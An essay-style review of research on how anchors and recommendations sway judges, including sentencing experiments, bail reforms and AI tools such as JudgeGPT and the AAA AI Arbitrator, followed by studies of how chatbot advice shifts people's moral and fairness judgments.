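*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports experiments in which German legal professionals saw sentencing demands that were openly random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who had seen the higher number gave longer sentences.

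In the other experiment, junior lawyers set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give the same two numbers, three or nine. Although 79 percent of them called the number irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled nine gave longer sentences than those who rolled three.

*Anchoring effect*, by the same group (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack), reports the size of the effect in a related experiment where a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the same crime. That difference is a little over a third of the 22-month gap between the demands, about the same share as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. Englich reports that experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers and felt more certain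 of their sentences.

American judges respond to irrelevant numbers as well. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) review their earlier experiments. In one, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first ruled on a frivolous motion that the claim was worth less than 75,000 dollars, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all rejected the motion, yet the group's average award was 882,000 dollars, compared with 1,249,000 among judges who never saw it. In another experiment, administrative law judges set compensation for a worker's mental anguish. The median award was 6,250 dollars when the worker mentioned a similar case on a court television show, and 50,000 when the worker added that the plaintiff on the show had won 415,300.

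Rachlinski and colleagues caution that some of the numbers in such studies may carry relevant information. A judge may infer from a silly motion that the defendant thinks the case is worth little, or from a large award on television that such injuries are serious. Of the earlier studies they review, they count only the dice experiment as a clear test of an irrelevant number, and they worry that throwing dice was so odd that participants may not have taken the task seriously. None of these judges was sentencing a real person. Still, no participant had reason to fear blame for departing from a dice roll, so a number can influence a trained lawyer even when it carries no information and ignoring it carries no risk of liability.

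### Miscalculated guidelines in Maryland

Clerical errors allow a similar test with real sentences. Maryland's judges receive a worksheet with a recommended range for each offender. Usually a probation agent or prosecutor scores the offence and the offender's record, finds the matching range in a printed table and copies it out. The guidelines are advisory. Judges stay within the range less than half the time and, unlike judges in some other states, don't have to explain why they depart from it.

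Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, recalculated the recommendations for 17,052 sentences between 2001 and 2004 and found mistakes in 10 percent, mostly because somebody had copied the wrong range from the table. Few people seem to have noticed these mistakes. A Baltimore public defender recalled spotting about one faulty worksheet a year, and the defence received the last of six carbon copies, which could be hard to read.

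The mistakes help isolate the effect of the recommendations because they had little to do with what the judge thought of the crime. Normally, a judge's sentence and the recommended sentence may both be long because judges and lawmakers take the same crime seriously. A copying error changes the recommendation without changing the crime. Recommendations that were too low were off by an average of about 18 months and shortened the sentence by nearly 8 months. Those that were too high were off by an average of about 27 months and lengthened the sentence by 4 months.

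The recommendations' influence varied with the type of crime. In drug cases, each month in a correct recommendation went with about 12 more days in the sentence, and each mistaken month changed the sentence by about 6 days. In violent crime cases, which had the most complicated worksheets, each month left out by mistake cut the sentence by about 22 days, as much as a correct month added. Each month included by mistake added about 13 days. In property cases, mistakes had no detectable effect.

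Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the worksheet when they know the type of crime well. This is plausible, but their count of earlier convictions doesn't fully support it. A typical drug case followed 297 convictions under the same law in that jurisdiction and year, compared with 13 for violent crimes and 10 for property crimes. By that measure, judges should have needed the worksheet most for property crimes. Bushway and colleagues also acknowledge that a few "mistakes" in drug cases may have been part of a plea bargain, which would exaggerate the effect of recommendations that were too high.

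The mistaken months contained no information, but the judges could not have known that. A judge who sensibly treats the worksheet as evidence of the usual punishment will also follow a faulty one, just as participants in the student-grading experiment followed a model they believed to be 85 percent accurate. Maryland therefore shows that an advisory number changes real sentences, even where judges can ignore it without giving a reason. It is harder to say whether the judges gave the number more weight than it deserved as evidence.

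### New recommendations on old scores in Kentucky

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. The version in use from March 2011 was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending. A court officer added up the points, from 0 to 24, and converted the total into a risk level of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge, who heard about the case and set bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but didn't have to.

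A new law that took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the scores were calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

The cut-off was a choice about values. About 90 percent of cases fell below it, although judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 percent. Matching their existing practice would have required a cut-off score of about 4 rather than 14. The legislature was using the old predictions to ask for much more leniency.

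Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Under the same law, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed which defendants came before the judges, so Albright excluded those offences. Albright then used two study designs.

One design compares how bail decisions changed over time for defendants at different risk levels. In June 2011, lenient bail in Kentucky jumped immediately for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants, who should also have benefited if something other than the reform had made judges more lenient. After adjusting for differences between cases, Albright estimates that the reform raised the rate of lenient bail for the first group by 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 31 percent. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to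 13.

The other design compares defendants just on either side of the cut-off. Those who scored 13 and 14 posed nearly the same risk, but only those who scored 13 received a recommendation for lenient bail. After the reform, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those who scored 14. Not all of that gap came from the recommendation, because defendants who scored 14 were also labeled "high risk" and more often had earlier felony convictions. Both of those differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, about 40 percent of the 16 percent rate of lenient bail among defendants who scored 14.

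Another complication is that the reform also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which some judges may not have heard before. To estimate how often judges heard it before the reform, Albright uses the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after. If judges responded to the label the same way whenever they heard it, they must have heard it in about 80 percent (7.9 / 9.9) of the earlier cases.

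At the upper line, the 6.2 points may include the effect of the "high risk" label in the other 20 percent of cases. The label's full effect in those cases is at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, so it contributes at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points, to the 6.2. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives Albright's headline figure of 30 to 40 percent.

| Group | Starting rate of lenient bail | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
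|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 | about 50% |
| Cases at the cut-off | 16% | 6.2 | about 40% |
| Cases at the cut-off, allowing for judges who had not heard the risk level before | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30 to 40% |
| Minor charges with a score of 0 | 66% | 14 to 15 | 22% |

The range of 30 to 40 percent corrects the estimate at the cut-off, not the 50 percent figure, which describes a much larger group of defendants. The range also depends heavily on the 80 percent figure. If judges had heard the risk level in only half of the earlier cases, the same arithmetic would put the lower limit at about zero. The estimate at the cut-off also has a good deal of statistical noise, because the data cover less than three months before the reform.

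That is why the last row of the table is so useful. It covers defendants who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors: no pending case, earlier conviction or missed hearing. Any judge could tell from the phone call that they were low-risk, so the official label should have given the judge no new information. Yet lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 points for this group too.

### Cover for a lenient decision

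Kentucky's reform gave most judges no new information for predicting what a defendant would do, because its recommendation followed automatically from a risk level they already knew. Albright concludes that the recommendation influenced judges by reducing the blame they would face for a mistake. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can now point out that the legislature recommended release.

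The earlier pretrial example shows how this could work. The judge gives a needless detention a weight of 1 and a bad release a weight of 2, and so releases anyone whose chance of causing trouble is at most one third. Suppose the recommendation removes half the blame for a bad release, reducing its weight to 1. The limit rises to one half, and the judge now releases a defendant with a 40 percent chance of causing trouble, even though the judge's estimate of that chance is the same as before.

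In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model of costly disagreement, fear of blame would make judges follow advice to jail but not advice to release. But Kentucky's judges did respond to advice to be lenient. Albright's version of the model can explain this because in it the recommendation removes blame for the visible mistake of releasing someone who should have been jailed.

The evidence about blame is anecdotal. New York judges reportedly told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after the office sought low bail for a man who later killed people. The office was criticized partly because the bail didn't fit his risk assessment. Albright had no measure of how much blame Kentucky's judges expected.

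Other explanations are still possible. Judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, but they did learn what the legislature wanted, in a statute they had sworn to apply. Some may have followed it out of respect for the law, or because the legislature's view made them reconsider how bad detention is. Others may have given lenient bail because it had become the easiest choice on a short phone call. The study's evidence against better prediction as the explanation is stronger than its evidence for liability. That may be why an undated abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website describes the results more generally, as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

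The bail records also don't show what judges thought was fair. A judge who used to set money bail for a first-time shoplifter may have come to see that as unjust, or may have felt all along that release was right and welcomed an excuse to grant it. Either explanation is consistent with the same rise in lenient bail.

Judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied, since a rise of 15 points from 31 percent brings lenient bail to about 46 percent. This helps explain why the same reform can look like a failure. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had "little to no impact on incarceration rates" and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Albright measured the terms that judges set at the first decision, but whether someone stays in jail also depends on whether they can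 pay and on any later review by a judge.

### Elections, and Virginia's cut-off

If judges follow recommendations because doing so protects them from blame, they should follow them more when they have more to lose. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) examined bail judges running in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, the judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

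Learning is a poor explanation for this pattern, because an algorithm's score is no more informative in October than in December. Ignoring a recommendation to detain may have few consequences for a judge in an ordinary month but serious ones in the weeks before an election. That would also help explain why the bail judges so often released defendants their algorithm recommended detaining.

But agreement with an algorithm can rise without the algorithm having any influence. If judges became harsher before elections, starting with the defendants who look most dangerous, they would detain more of the people the algorithm flags even if they never saw its advice. To separate this effect from the algorithm's influence, researchers would have to compare how decisions change before elections in courts that use an algorithm and in courts that don't.

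Stevenson and Doleac found a gap in punishment at Virginia's cut-off for diversion that resembles the one at Kentucky's. A tiny difference in score can't justify much difference in punishment, so the recommendation itself seems to have had an effect. It was again a recommendation for leniency, which fits the idea that judges want protection from blame. Its influence had limits, though, since Virginia's judges didn't give up their leniency toward young offenders.

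Albright also cites Hausman's study of American immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was caused by removing the recommendations.

### A language model in Pakistan's trial courts

All of these tools produce a score or a recommended range, and a judge can check most of them by adding up points. A language model can supply the legal research, the reasoning and the text of the judgment. The largest test of one in court took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. When a judge asks a question, the system finds the ten most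 relevant passages, adds them to the question and produces an answer that cites them in footnotes.

The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. One group of 1,197 received access to JudgeGPT and six evening classes on how to use it. Another 180 received access and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 took the general course without access. The first group was so large because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to have the tool and training.

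The type of training strongly affected how much judges used the system. Compared with judges who had no access, those with the specific training each submitted about 212 more questions and requests, while those who took the general course each submitted about 25 more.

The trial's best-known result is that courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, so the researchers couldn't compare the three groups directly. They asked whether districts with a larger share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and its training in March 2024 resolved more cases by the end of that year. The median district, where about 20 percent of judges had received both, resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year than the statistical model predicts for a district where none had.

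That figure is surprisingly large. If only the treated judges worked faster, each would have had to resolve about 32 percent more cases to raise the district's total by 6.3 percent. Yet trained judges sent JudgeGPT a little over 200 messages in their first 40 weeks, a period in which an average judge in the trial would decide more than 1,000 cases. A tool that judges consult about once every five cases could save a lot of time on the difficult ones, or treated judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues. But differences between districts may also explain part of the increase, and the data cover only one year after the training.

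Faster decisions didn't lead to more appeals. The appeal rate fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1 percent, but the evidence for this drop is only suggestive because it isn't statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. It will take years to learn whether higher courts overturn more or fewer of the decisions.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 percent for judges without access. Because a GPT model might be biased towards prose that another GPT model helped to write, two Pakistani lawyers also compared some of the pairs without knowing which judgment was the later one. Their combined verdict matched the model's 71 percent of the time, about as often as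 the lawyers agreed with each other.

None of this tests whether rulings moved toward the AI's view. A judge could adopt JudgeGPT's opinion on who should win a land dispute, write it up clearly and attract no appeal. The messages judges typed give some idea of how often this might happen. Nearly 60 percent asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judging, asking the system to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance.

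A fifth of the average trained judge's messages is about 40 in 40 weeks. Even if each concerned a different case, they would cover roughly 4 percent of the caseload. This is an average, so some judges may have delegated constantly and many never. Delegation also matters to a litigant whose judge asked a chatbot for the right decision, however rare it is. Training seems to have encouraged judges to decide first and then ask for help with the wording.

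The researchers could fairly easily design a direct test of whether JudgeGPT influences judges' decisions. They could give it the files from cases decided by judges with and without access to it, record the outcome it recommends in each, and see whether the judges with access agreed with it more often. The comparison is needed because JudgeGPT's recommendations could match judges' decisions without influencing them, if it is good at predicting what judges would decide anyway.

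The surveys of the judges suggest that such tests will get harder. Before the trial, only about 25 percent said they were familiar with any large language model. In the follow-up survey, about 55 percent of the judges without access to JudgeGPT called themselves frequent users of generative AI. Specific training raised the share of frequent users by a further 13 points. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures don't measure growth exactly, but many judges in the comparison group were clearly using AI. If they were asking other chatbots about their cases, the trial would understate how much AI had changed the rulings.

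### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute choose in place of a court, now have a system that proposes the outcome of a case. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025) handles construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing, without witnesses. The kitchen dispute would be a natural candidate.

Both the builder and the homeowner would have to agree to use the AI system. Otherwise, the case would go to ordinary arbitration. If they agreed, they would submit their claims and evidence, and the system would summarise each side's position. Each of them could then check the summary for accuracy. Next, the system would analyse the evidence, apply the law and draft an award. A specially trained human arbitrator would review the draft, revise it if necessary and issue the final, binding award.

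An award in a payment dispute has to specify who owes how much, so the AI's figure would first appear in the draft, after the parties had approved the summary but before the arbitrator had ruled on anything. The association's description includes no step in which the arbitrator settles on a figure before reading the draft. An arbitrator who would have awarded 24,000 dollars after reading the file alone might therefore never form that view, and no one could calculate how much the AI's figure of 18,000 dollars had influenced the award.

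The parties never see the draft, so the homeowner can't pressure the arbitrator by complaining that the award is higher than the AI proposed. This should also keep the 18,000 from becoming a focal point in the parties' own bargaining. But neither side can point out mistakes in the AI's reasoning, apart from any they caught in the summary. Only the arbitrator can catch the rest, and the association says the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting the system's mistakes.

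How well this works depends on how closely arbitrators read. The association reports that early tests cut the time a case takes by 20 to 25 percent and its cost by at least 35 percent. Some of the saving presumably comes from arbitrators doing less. That may be harmless if the system has organised hundreds of invoices correctly. But if arbitrators begin to sign drafts after a quick look, they provide only nominal oversight. In the German experiments, random numbers influenced judges who thought them irrelevant, and an arbitrator has much better reasons to take the system's draft seriously.

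Some of those reasons concern evidence. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, so a proposed sum may predict well what its arbitrators would usually award. An arbitrator who moves toward it would be following something like precedent. The argument weakens if later versions are trained on awards that began as the system's own drafts, because the precedents would partly be copies of its earlier proposals.

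It isn't clear how many disputes the system had handled by late 2026. The American Arbitration Association reports the system's savings without saying how many cases they come from or how often arbitrators change the draft. Even a complete record of changes would be as poor a measure of influence as judges' override rates, because it wouldn't show how often arbitrators would have reached the same sum without the draft.

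## Whether AI proposals change what people judge right or fair

Psychologists have run experiments that ask people directly about moral dilemmas and imaginary legal cases, to test whether an AI proposal changes what people think is right or fair as well as what they do. Court records show what judges decided, but not whether they thought their decisions were right.

### Advice on a footbridge

In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a footbridge onto the tracks, which would stop the trolley but kill the stranger. Someone who judges actions by their consequences may favour pushing, since one death is better than five. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a mere tool will refuse, as most people do.

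Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested how far advice changes this judgment. In May 2023 they showed participants a question about sacrificing one person to save five, together with an answer ChatGPT had given in December 2022. ChatGPT then sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, so the researchers had real answers on both sides. Some participants read the full answer, while others read only the sentence containing the advice. Some learned that it came from ChatGPT, and the rest thought it came from an unnamed "moral advisor". These differences produced eight groups, with 1,269 people in total. The table shows how many of them then said that pushing the stranger was right.

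| Adviser and form of advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, advice only | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, advice only | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice made a large difference, but the researchers detected no additional effect from the arguments. With ChatGPT as the adviser, the gap was 11 points smaller when participants read an argument. Given the group sizes, that difference has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so the argument might have widened the gap by two or three points, but probably not by more.

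Those old transcripts contain only a few sentences of argument, and today's models argue better. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the experiment, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on this dilemma. They also counted only participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They planned this in advance, and it makes sense in a study of how advice works, but it excludes people who gave the advice little attention. If a fifth of the participants failed the check and the advice had no effect on them, a 43-point gap among the rest would shrink to 34 points across all participants.

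A bigger limitation is that nobody judged the dilemma without advice, so the percentages don't show how far each piece of advice moved people. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough baseline. Of the 130 younger and older adults tested in Japan, 27 percent thought pushing was appropriate before they saw any advice. If Krügel and colleagues' participants would have answered the same way, ChatGPT's reasoned advice not to push had no effect, while its advice to push persuaded about 59 percent of those who would otherwise have refused (43 / 73). The true baseline may have been different, but if a clear majority would have refused to push without advice, most of the gap must come from the advice to push.

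Tamura and colleagues then challenged their participants' answers. Each participant watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again. On the footbridge dilemma, 37 percent switched sides. In a milder version, where pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person, 32 percent did. Participants were more likely to switch if they had found the judgment difficult, but not if they trusted AI more. Some of these reversals may have had little to do with AI, because the study had no comparison group that heard the same arguments from a person or answered twice without hearing any. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer just before the video, and some may have taken this as a hint that their answer was wrong.

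### Reasons and verdicts

Krügel and colleagues think people follow moral advice because it offers an easy way out of a painful choice, and justify doing so afterwards. They point to the ratings participants gave after judging the dilemma. Among people who followed reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the adviser's moral authority lower than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6). Yet they rated the advice itself as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the words were identical. Krügel and colleagues suggest these participants were making up for the chatbot's lack of authority by telling themselves that its advice was sound.

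The ratings fit that explanation but don't establish it, because they compare only the people who followed the advice. People who see little moral authority in a chatbot may follow its advice only if it seems especially plausible, while others may follow a moral advisor because of the title alone. The followers in the two groups would then differ even though the researchers had assigned everyone at random. If Krügel and colleagues are right, however, people who have gone along with a proposal may call it fair because they went along with it, and researchers should take that into account when they interpret fairness ratings.

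Reasons seem to matter little in more ordinary dilemmas, too. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies using everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In one, good reasons persuaded participants no more than a bare recommendation did, while absurd reasons may have persuaded them less. In another, participants first dealt with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice, but this made no detectable difference to how persuasive its later advice was. In the remaining study, participants were equally persuaded by advice labelled as coming from a language model and advice labelled as coming from a human philosopher, although they rated human advisers as more trustworthy.

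These results fit poorly with the view that people treat AI advice as evidence. Someone weighing evidence should give less weight to an adviser who has just talked nonsense, or whose moral authority they doubt. Landes and colleagues suggest that people instead check each answer for obvious faults and accept it if it seems good enough. That involves some scrutiny, but people would still accept many plausible answers that they would reject after thinking longer.

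Landes and colleagues care about this because they distinguish deferring to an adviser from weighing the adviser's reasons. If a friend says that eating meat is wrong and a person believes it only because the friend said so, the person has deferred. If the friend instead describes how farmers treat animals and the person finds that troubling, the person has a reason of their own, which they can apply to other cases and even use against the friend. Likewise, an arbitrator who has accepted the AI's argument about the leaking sink can use it to criticise the AI's next figure, which they couldn't do if they had accepted only the 18,000.

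Deference is also risky because a model's verdict can depend on how people ask for it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' moral judgments held up fairly well when superficial wording changed, but not when the point of view did. Changes in the procedure for obtaining a verdict caused the most reversals. Designers choose this procedure when, for example, they decide whether a model must pick a label or can write free-form advice. People who defer to the verdict may therefore adopt a moral view that depends on how the interface happened to be designed.

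But participants who read only a single sentence of advice may still have relied on a reason they already knew. The words "sacrifice one person to save five others" contain the main argument for pushing, and most adults can supply the argument against it. In a complicated dispute over a kitchen, a bare figure of 18,000 gives the parties much less to reason from, so the AI's explanation might have more influence. Explanations can matter outside morality. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendation than when it simply gives one.

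### Two weeks later

Krügel and colleagues asked for a judgment immediately after the advice, so its influence on their participants may have been temporary. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether changes last. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from duties that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), and the other from what produces the most overall well-being (utilitarianism).

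In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and then judged it again. The conversations averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

Someone who refuses to push the stranger may care a lot about the rule against killing or very little about the five people on the track. To separate these, Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater benefit, so the two moral theories conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both theories reject the act. The method assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability U. When they don't, they follow the rule against harm with probability D. They therefore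 reject the act in a share (1 − U) × D of the conflicting dilemmas and a share U + (1 − U) × D of the others. Subtracting the first share from the second leaves U, and D follows:

U = share rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

D = share rejected when they conflict / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in nine of the ten dilemmas where the theories agree and six of the ten where they conflict. U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and D is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. If they later reject it in nine and three, respectively, U doubles to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75. The person has become much more willing to judge by consequences but still has a fairly strong aversion to causing harm.

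Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. The scores below are standardised, so 0 is about the average of all measurements and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot and the inclination it promoted | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 72% |
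| Consequences (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 81% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the shift toward duties faded a little while the shift toward consequences stayed stable, because only the first decline was statistically significant. The last column suggests that the two declines differed only slightly. The main finding is much firmer. The study had no group without a chatbot, but practice or boredom can't easily explain why two randomly chosen groups moved in different directions.

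*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found changes that lasted two weeks. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, the average of the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people whose ratings it tried to raise, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings hardly changed for acts where a second chatbot kept to neutral topics instead of discussing morality.

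This design is weaker than Lyu and colleagues' because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

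Participants also said how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. These answers changed much less consistently than their judgments of immorality, so a study that measured only punishment would have missed most of the chatbot's influence. The difference may be entirely because the chatbot was instructed to influence judgments of immorality. Even so, a person's view of how wrong an act is can evidently shift without much change in what they want done about it.

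Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment and Lyu and colleagues' study seem to support different explanations of how AI changes moral judgments, but they tested different things. In the footbridge experiment, a single sentence of advice was enough to change judgments, so the verdict itself appears to have caused the change. Lyu and colleagues' participants kept much of their new outlook for two weeks, which the researchers take as a sign that they had internalised the arguments. However, Krügel and colleagues did not test whether the effect of bare advice lasted, and Lyu and colleagues' participants received arguments, verdicts and a conversation together, with no group given verdicts alone.

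People may therefore change a judgment without being given reasons, but the change may last only if they are given them. Alternatively, people may have remembered their earlier answers when they saw the same 20 dilemmas two weeks later. To test these explanations, researchers could give one group only verdicts, a second group verdicts with arguments and a third group neither, then test everyone on new dilemmas two weeks later. A group given arguments without verdicts would be harder to include, because a one-sided argument makes the verdict obvious.

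### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues ran a second study, with 274 Americans and a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, to test whether the shift carried over to new questions. Each chatbot again shifted people toward the outlook it argued for. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the duty chatbot scored 0.63 higher on D and 0.60 lower on U, and people who talked to the consequences chatbot scored 0.61 higher on U.

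Everyone then rated 11 imaginary new policies, including abortion freedom, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. Although the chatbots had not discussed politics, Lyu and colleagues report that the duty chatbot, by strengthening people's duty-based inclination, made them less willing to vote for each policy. These effects ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The consequences chatbot had no significant effect through the inclination it strengthened, perhaps because people who care about a policy's consequences can disagree about what they will be.

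Those figures are "indirect effects", which researchers calculate by multiplying two estimates. The first is the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations, which random assignment makes trustworthy. The second is the association between those inclinations and people's views on policy, which is less secure because the inclinations themselves weren't randomly assigned. For instance, people who reject harm in every dilemma may also be more religious, and may have opposed abortion before the experiment. An indirect effect can therefore look substantial even if people who talked to the duty chatbot had much the same views on abortion afterwards as the control group.

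It is also odd that the duty chatbot lowered support for both torture and a ban on guns, since a principled opponent of torture might well support the ban. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with a stronger sense of duty prefer not to act when acting might violate a moral value, and so keep to the status quo. A simpler possibility is that participants picked up a habit of saying no. The duty-based answer to all 20 dilemmas is that the act is inappropriate, and someone who always gives that answer gets the highest possible D and a U of zero. In the second study, the duty chatbot moved people toward this combination. If half the policies had been proposals to repeal something, the researchers could have distinguished a new moral outlook from a general reluctance to approve.

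### Finding a plan fair and accepting it

In the dilemmas, people judge right and wrong as bystanders, but in a dispute they judge a proposal that will cost or pay them money. They may refuse a proposal they think is fair. Suppose the homeowner thinks 18,000 is a fair price for the kitchen but expects that going to court would cost only 17,000, with 15,000 awarded to the builder and 2,000 in legal costs. The homeowner then has a selfish reason to refuse a fair settlement. People may also accept a proposal they think is unfair, like the tired homeowner who signs but still feels cheated.

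Park (2026), in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, studied both judgments in an experiment with 1,000 people in South Korea on court-attached mediation, where the parties can reject any proposal. Park varied whether a chatbot acted as mediator and whether an AI system drafted the settlement plan. Participants were sceptical of AI mediation at first but became much less so after going through the process and reading the plan. They judged the AI-drafted plans fairer and more accurate than the human-drafted ones. These results qualify surveys in which people say they are reluctant to take part in processes that involve AI.

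Yet the higher fairness ratings did not clearly increase acceptance. ALSA's *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), an earlier conference abstract, reports that neither the chatbot mediator nor the AI-drafted plan significantly affected people's willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the mediation. Park's later abstract seems to contradict this, reporting that perceptions of fairness and accuracy "fully mediated acceptance and satisfaction".

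Both statements could be true. Suppose AI drafting raises a plan's fairness rating by 0.3 points, and each extra point of fairness goes with an extra 0.4 points of willingness to accept. The indirect effect is then 0.12 points. An experiment may estimate each link precisely enough for this effect to be statistically significant, but still have a margin of error of ±0.15 points on the overall difference in acceptance. The AI's plan would then have a small advantage, entirely through perceived fairness, that is too small to detect in the acceptance figures. As in the policy study, the link between fairness and acceptance is only an association, and participants who already want to accept a plan may be inclined to call it fair.

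Who makes an offer can also affect whether people accept it, even when the sum is the same. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites work by Dvorak and colleagues, in which people raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer, and by Borthakur and colleagues, in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a human. Participants may have been more generous to Park's AI because it was a mediator or drafter with no share to win, whereas the AI in these games was an opponent.

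People can even commit to a proposal before they have any view of its fairness. *AI Mediation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a real mediation in which the parties agreed to abide by a figure from ChatGPT before seeing it. The figure was $275,000, and they settled at $270,000. They accepted the procedure before they could judge whether the figure was fair, perhaps because they trusted ChatGPT's neutrality or were tired of arguing.

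### When a human signs off

A person who loses a case may still comply if they think the court reached its decision properly. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just. In their own experiments, ordinary people judged proceedings before a machine less fair than proceedings before a human judge. A government that wants to use AI in court therefore has a practical interest in closing this "fairness gap", regardless of how good the machine's decisions are.

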